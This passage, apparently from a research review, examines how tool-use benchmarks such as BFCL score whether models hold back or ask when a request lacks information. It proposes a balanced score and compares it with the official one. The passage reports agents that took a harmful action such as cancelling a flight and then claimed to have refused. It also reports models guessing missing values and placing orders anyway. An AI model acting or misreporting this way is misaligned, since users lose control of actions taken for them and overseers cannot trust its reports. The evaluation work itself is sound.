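| API-Bank, removed information | 89.5 | 88.3 | 77.4 |
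| ToolBench, swapped tool | 72.3 | 76.5 | 72.6 |
| ToolBench, removed information | 57.1 | 74.5 | 71.5 |

On API-Bank, GPT-4's lead over Llama grows by about three points on removals, but its lead over GPT-4o shrinks slightly. On ToolBench, GPT-4 falls far behind both models. A large bias in GPT-4's favour therefore seems unlikely, but these results don't rule out a bias, because removals and swaps test somewhat different skills.

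GPT-4's judgements of explanations are more doubtful. It approved 272 of its own 273 explanations, and the human check covered only those by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The high approval rate may not be due to favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) re-examined four studies of models that prefer their own answers, and attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured preference to the judge's uncertainty about hard items. But even without favouritism, GPT-4 could have approved a wrong explanation because it shared the misunderstanding behind it. Someone would have to read a sample of GPT-4's explanations to find out whether this happened.

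Builders can avoid most of these problems by leaving the editing model out of the test or by using several editing models. With several, they can also compare each model's score on its own edits with its score on the other models' edits.

### The turn that BFCL does not score

Even with sound pairs, a benchmark shows little about how a model handles missing information if its scorer ignores the relevant response. Patil and colleagues list abstention among the abilities BFCL evaluates, but Liu and Han found that the official scorer for the multi-turn part skips the turn on which the model should ask for the missing information.

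For each turn, BFCL has a list of reference calls. The scorer runs these calls in one copy of a simulated environment and the model's calls in another. It then compares the two environments and checks that the model has obtained the information the reference calls return. If the reference contains a call and the model makes none, the model fails the whole item. When information is missing, the model shouldn't make a call, so the reference list is empty. The scorer then has nothing to compare and moves on to the next turn, in which the user supplies the missing information.

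BFCL's developers added a check for this turn on 31 October 2024 but removed it eight days later. They said they would instead assess whether the model could do the task once it had the missing information. That is worth measuring, but a model can do well on it without detecting that anything was missing.

The share-buying item shows how odd the results can be. The user doesn't name a stock at first, then gives Apple's symbol in the next turn. Qwen3.6-27B correctly guessed Apple and ordered the shares immediately. When the user then gave the symbol, it had nothing left to buy, so it made no call and failed. In a run where its instructions discouraged questions, GPT-5.4 tried to buy a stock called "PROM". The simulator rejected the order, and GPT-5.4 went on to pass. The scorer didn't consider whether either model should have guessed.

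A model can even fail an item by asking questions, because the user follows a fixed script and never answers them. If the model asks again in the next turn, perhaps to confirm the order, it fails for not making a call.

Guessing is sometimes penalized, because a wrong action can spoil the environment for later turns. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model places an order while the ordering function is supposedly unavailable, then orders again once BFCL restores the function. The researchers also intercepted suspect calls on the turn with missing information and replaced them with a fixed refusal. Official scores rose in 11 of 12 combinations of model and category, by up to 13 points. Holding back can therefore raise a model's score indirectly, but the scorer still can't distinguish a model that held back from one whose guess did no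 damage.

### A balanced score for matched pairs

Liu and Han score the skipped turn by comparing it with the complete version of the same turn. They ask only whether the model attempted an action that would change something. Lookups don't count, so a model may check the account balance before it asks which shares to buy. An attempt counts even if the simulator rejects it. The score is the average of two percentages:

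balanced score = ½ × (complete turns on which the model acts + incomplete turns on which it does not act)

Always acting and always asking both score 50. To score higher, a model has to behave differently when the information is missing.

This works only if the complete turn calls for an action, because a model that never acts would score 100 on any other pair. Excluding those other pairs and the construction errors left 223 pairs. The table gives the results in percent, along with the official score on the incomplete versions of the same items.

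| Model | Official score | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7 | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1 | 89.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5 | 91.5 | 63.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7 | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.0 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.9 | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 |

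GPT-5.4 ranks first on the balanced score but sixth of seven on the official one. Qwen3.6-27B, which leads on the official score, ranks fifth on the balanced one. The official score therefore doesn't rank these models by whether they hold back at the right time.

The balanced score doesn't firmly establish GPT-5.4 as the best model, though. The top six models are within five points of one another, and GPT-5.4's own score has a margin of error of more than three points. Each model also attempted each item only once, and the margin of error doesn't include any variation between attempts.

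The models differ more in how they reach their scores. GPT-5.4 failed to act on 37 of the 223 complete turns. On some it asked for an order number or login details, and on others it stated the price of a purchase and asked for approval. The balanced score counts all of these turns as mistakes because the user has already given the necessary information, but many people would want an assistant to confirm a purchase. Gemma 4 E4B also failed to act on 37 complete turns, but on 12 of them it produced nothing because its run had already ended. Two models can therefore have the same percentage in this column even if one is cautious and the other is unreliable.

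Not acting on an incomplete turn doesn't prove that a model detected the gap either. Liu and Han had DeepSeek V4 Flash review the 970 responses in which a model held back. It classified 86.5% as asking for the missing information or reporting that a function was unavailable, and 5% as carrying on as if the task were done or the value were known. Most of the restraint therefore seems deliberate, although DeepSeek V4 Flash was also one of the models under test.

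Zhao and colleagues independently noticed the same skipped turn and tested 26 models. Their program sorts each response by its wording and checks whether the model asks a question anywhere in the conversation. On the 200 items with a missing value, xLAM-2-70B, a model trained specifically to use tools, asked in 8.5% of the conversations but officially scored 74.5%. GPT-5 asked in 97.5% and scored 41.0%. Some of GPT-5's questions may have come on other turns, but a gap this large supports Liu and Han's finding that the official score doesn't reward asking.

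For GPT-5.4, however, the two studies' results seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues found a question in 44% of its conversations with a missing value, while Liu and Han found that it refrained from acting on 89% of the incomplete turns. The studies' different definitions could explain much of this gap. Zhao and colleagues' program gives each response one label and checks for a refusal before it checks for a question. It might therefore class "I can't place the order without a symbol" as a refusal, even though the response names the missing value.

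The settings must have differed as well, because GPT-5.4's official score over all four multi-turn categories is 51.6% in one study and 34.0% in the other. A reader comparing models across studies could easily mistake such a gap for a difference in ability.

### What one added instruction changes

Liu and Han also changed the models' instructions to see how the two scores would respond. They told GPT-5.4 to act as soon as it had enough information, without asking questions or refusing. The first condition should have protected it against guessing, but it acted more often on complete and incomplete turns alike:

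| GPT-5.4 | Normal | Told to act |
|---|---|---|
| Acts when complete | 83.4% | 97.8% |
| Holds back when incomplete | 78.0% | 65.9% |
| Balanced score | 80.7 | 81.8 |
| Official score, value missing | 31.5% | 45.0% |

The balanced score barely changed because the gain on complete turns offset the loss on incomplete ones. The official score rose by 13.5 points on items with a missing value, 16 on items with a missing function, and 23.5 on complete items. GPT-5.4 would have moved up the leaderboard without having become better at telling whether it had enough information.

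The gains came from other turns. Liu and Han examined the 83 items that went from fail to pass. In about 55% of them, GPT-5.4 had originally received the missing information but stopped making calls on a later turn. With the new instruction, it kept making them. The instruction discouraged questions and refusals and also encouraged persistence, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most. Persistence is useful, and a benchmark may reasonably reward it, but the official score counts it in a category that is supposed to test something else.

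Gemma 4 31B received the opposite instruction, to ask a question before acting if anything was missing or unclear. It refrained from acting on 70.9% of the incomplete turns, up from 59.2%, and acted on 95.1% of the complete ones, down from 97.8%. Its balanced score rose by 4.5 points, but its official score fell in three of the four categories and was almost unchanged in the fourth. A developer who tuned a model to the official score would therefore have a reason to discourage questions.

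Gemma's improvement also shows that a low balanced score is not enough to conclude that a model cannot recognise missing information. Gemma held back more selectively after one instruction was added, so some of its earlier guesses reflected its default behaviour rather than an inability. A low score shows only that the model did not hold back selectively with the instructions it was given.

### Stricter scoring and newer models

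*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a stricter score. Its benchmark has 263 matched pairs, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. A model that always acts or always refuses therefore scores 0, and one that decides at random can expect at most 25%.

Scores that require a model to handle both turns in a pair correctly aren't comparable with balanced scores, because they are stricter and look worse for the same behaviour. GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of Liu and Han's complete turns and refrained from acting on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. It could have handled both turns correctly in anywhere from 61% to 78% of the pairs, depending on how often its two kinds of mistake occurred in the same pair.

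Of the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on pairs with a missing parameter, at 69.4%. GPT-5.5 reached 60.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 55.3%. Each kind of gap has only 30 to 39 pairs, so these figures could be off by about 15 points and don't reliably rank the three. They suggest that the strongest models of early 2026 still often acted on incomplete requests or stopped on complete ones. Across the benchmark's eight kinds of problem, models handled 81% of the complete tasks correctly on average, but only 59% of those on which they should have stopped.

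Liu and colleagues check both the agent's calls and its final message, which reveals failures that checking only one would miss. In 2.6% of the tasks on which agents should have stopped, they took the harmful action and then claimed to have refused. For example, an agent might cancel a flight before it finds that it can't book a replacement. A test of the final message alone would count this as a success. In another 17.8%, the agent took no harmful action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. A test of the calls alone would give it full credit.

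Results for newer models are scarce. Kovalenko and Redchych ran BFCL with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had official scores of 42.5% and 55.5% on the 200 conversations with a missing value. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a much smaller model trained for tool use, scored 64.5%, although it asked a question instead of making a call on only 26 turns in those conversations.

They also tried a scripted user who answers some of the model's questions. Haiku's score on these items rose to 50.0%, which suggests that the silent user had lowered its score. The scripted user still gave no answer on the turn with the missing value, because the next message supplies that value, so the improvement had to come from questions on other turns.

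Neither Claude model has a published balanced score, and their official scores don't show how often they guess when a value is missing. Liu and Han's scorer needs only the stored output of a BFCL run, so it could measure this for the existing runs without calling either model again.
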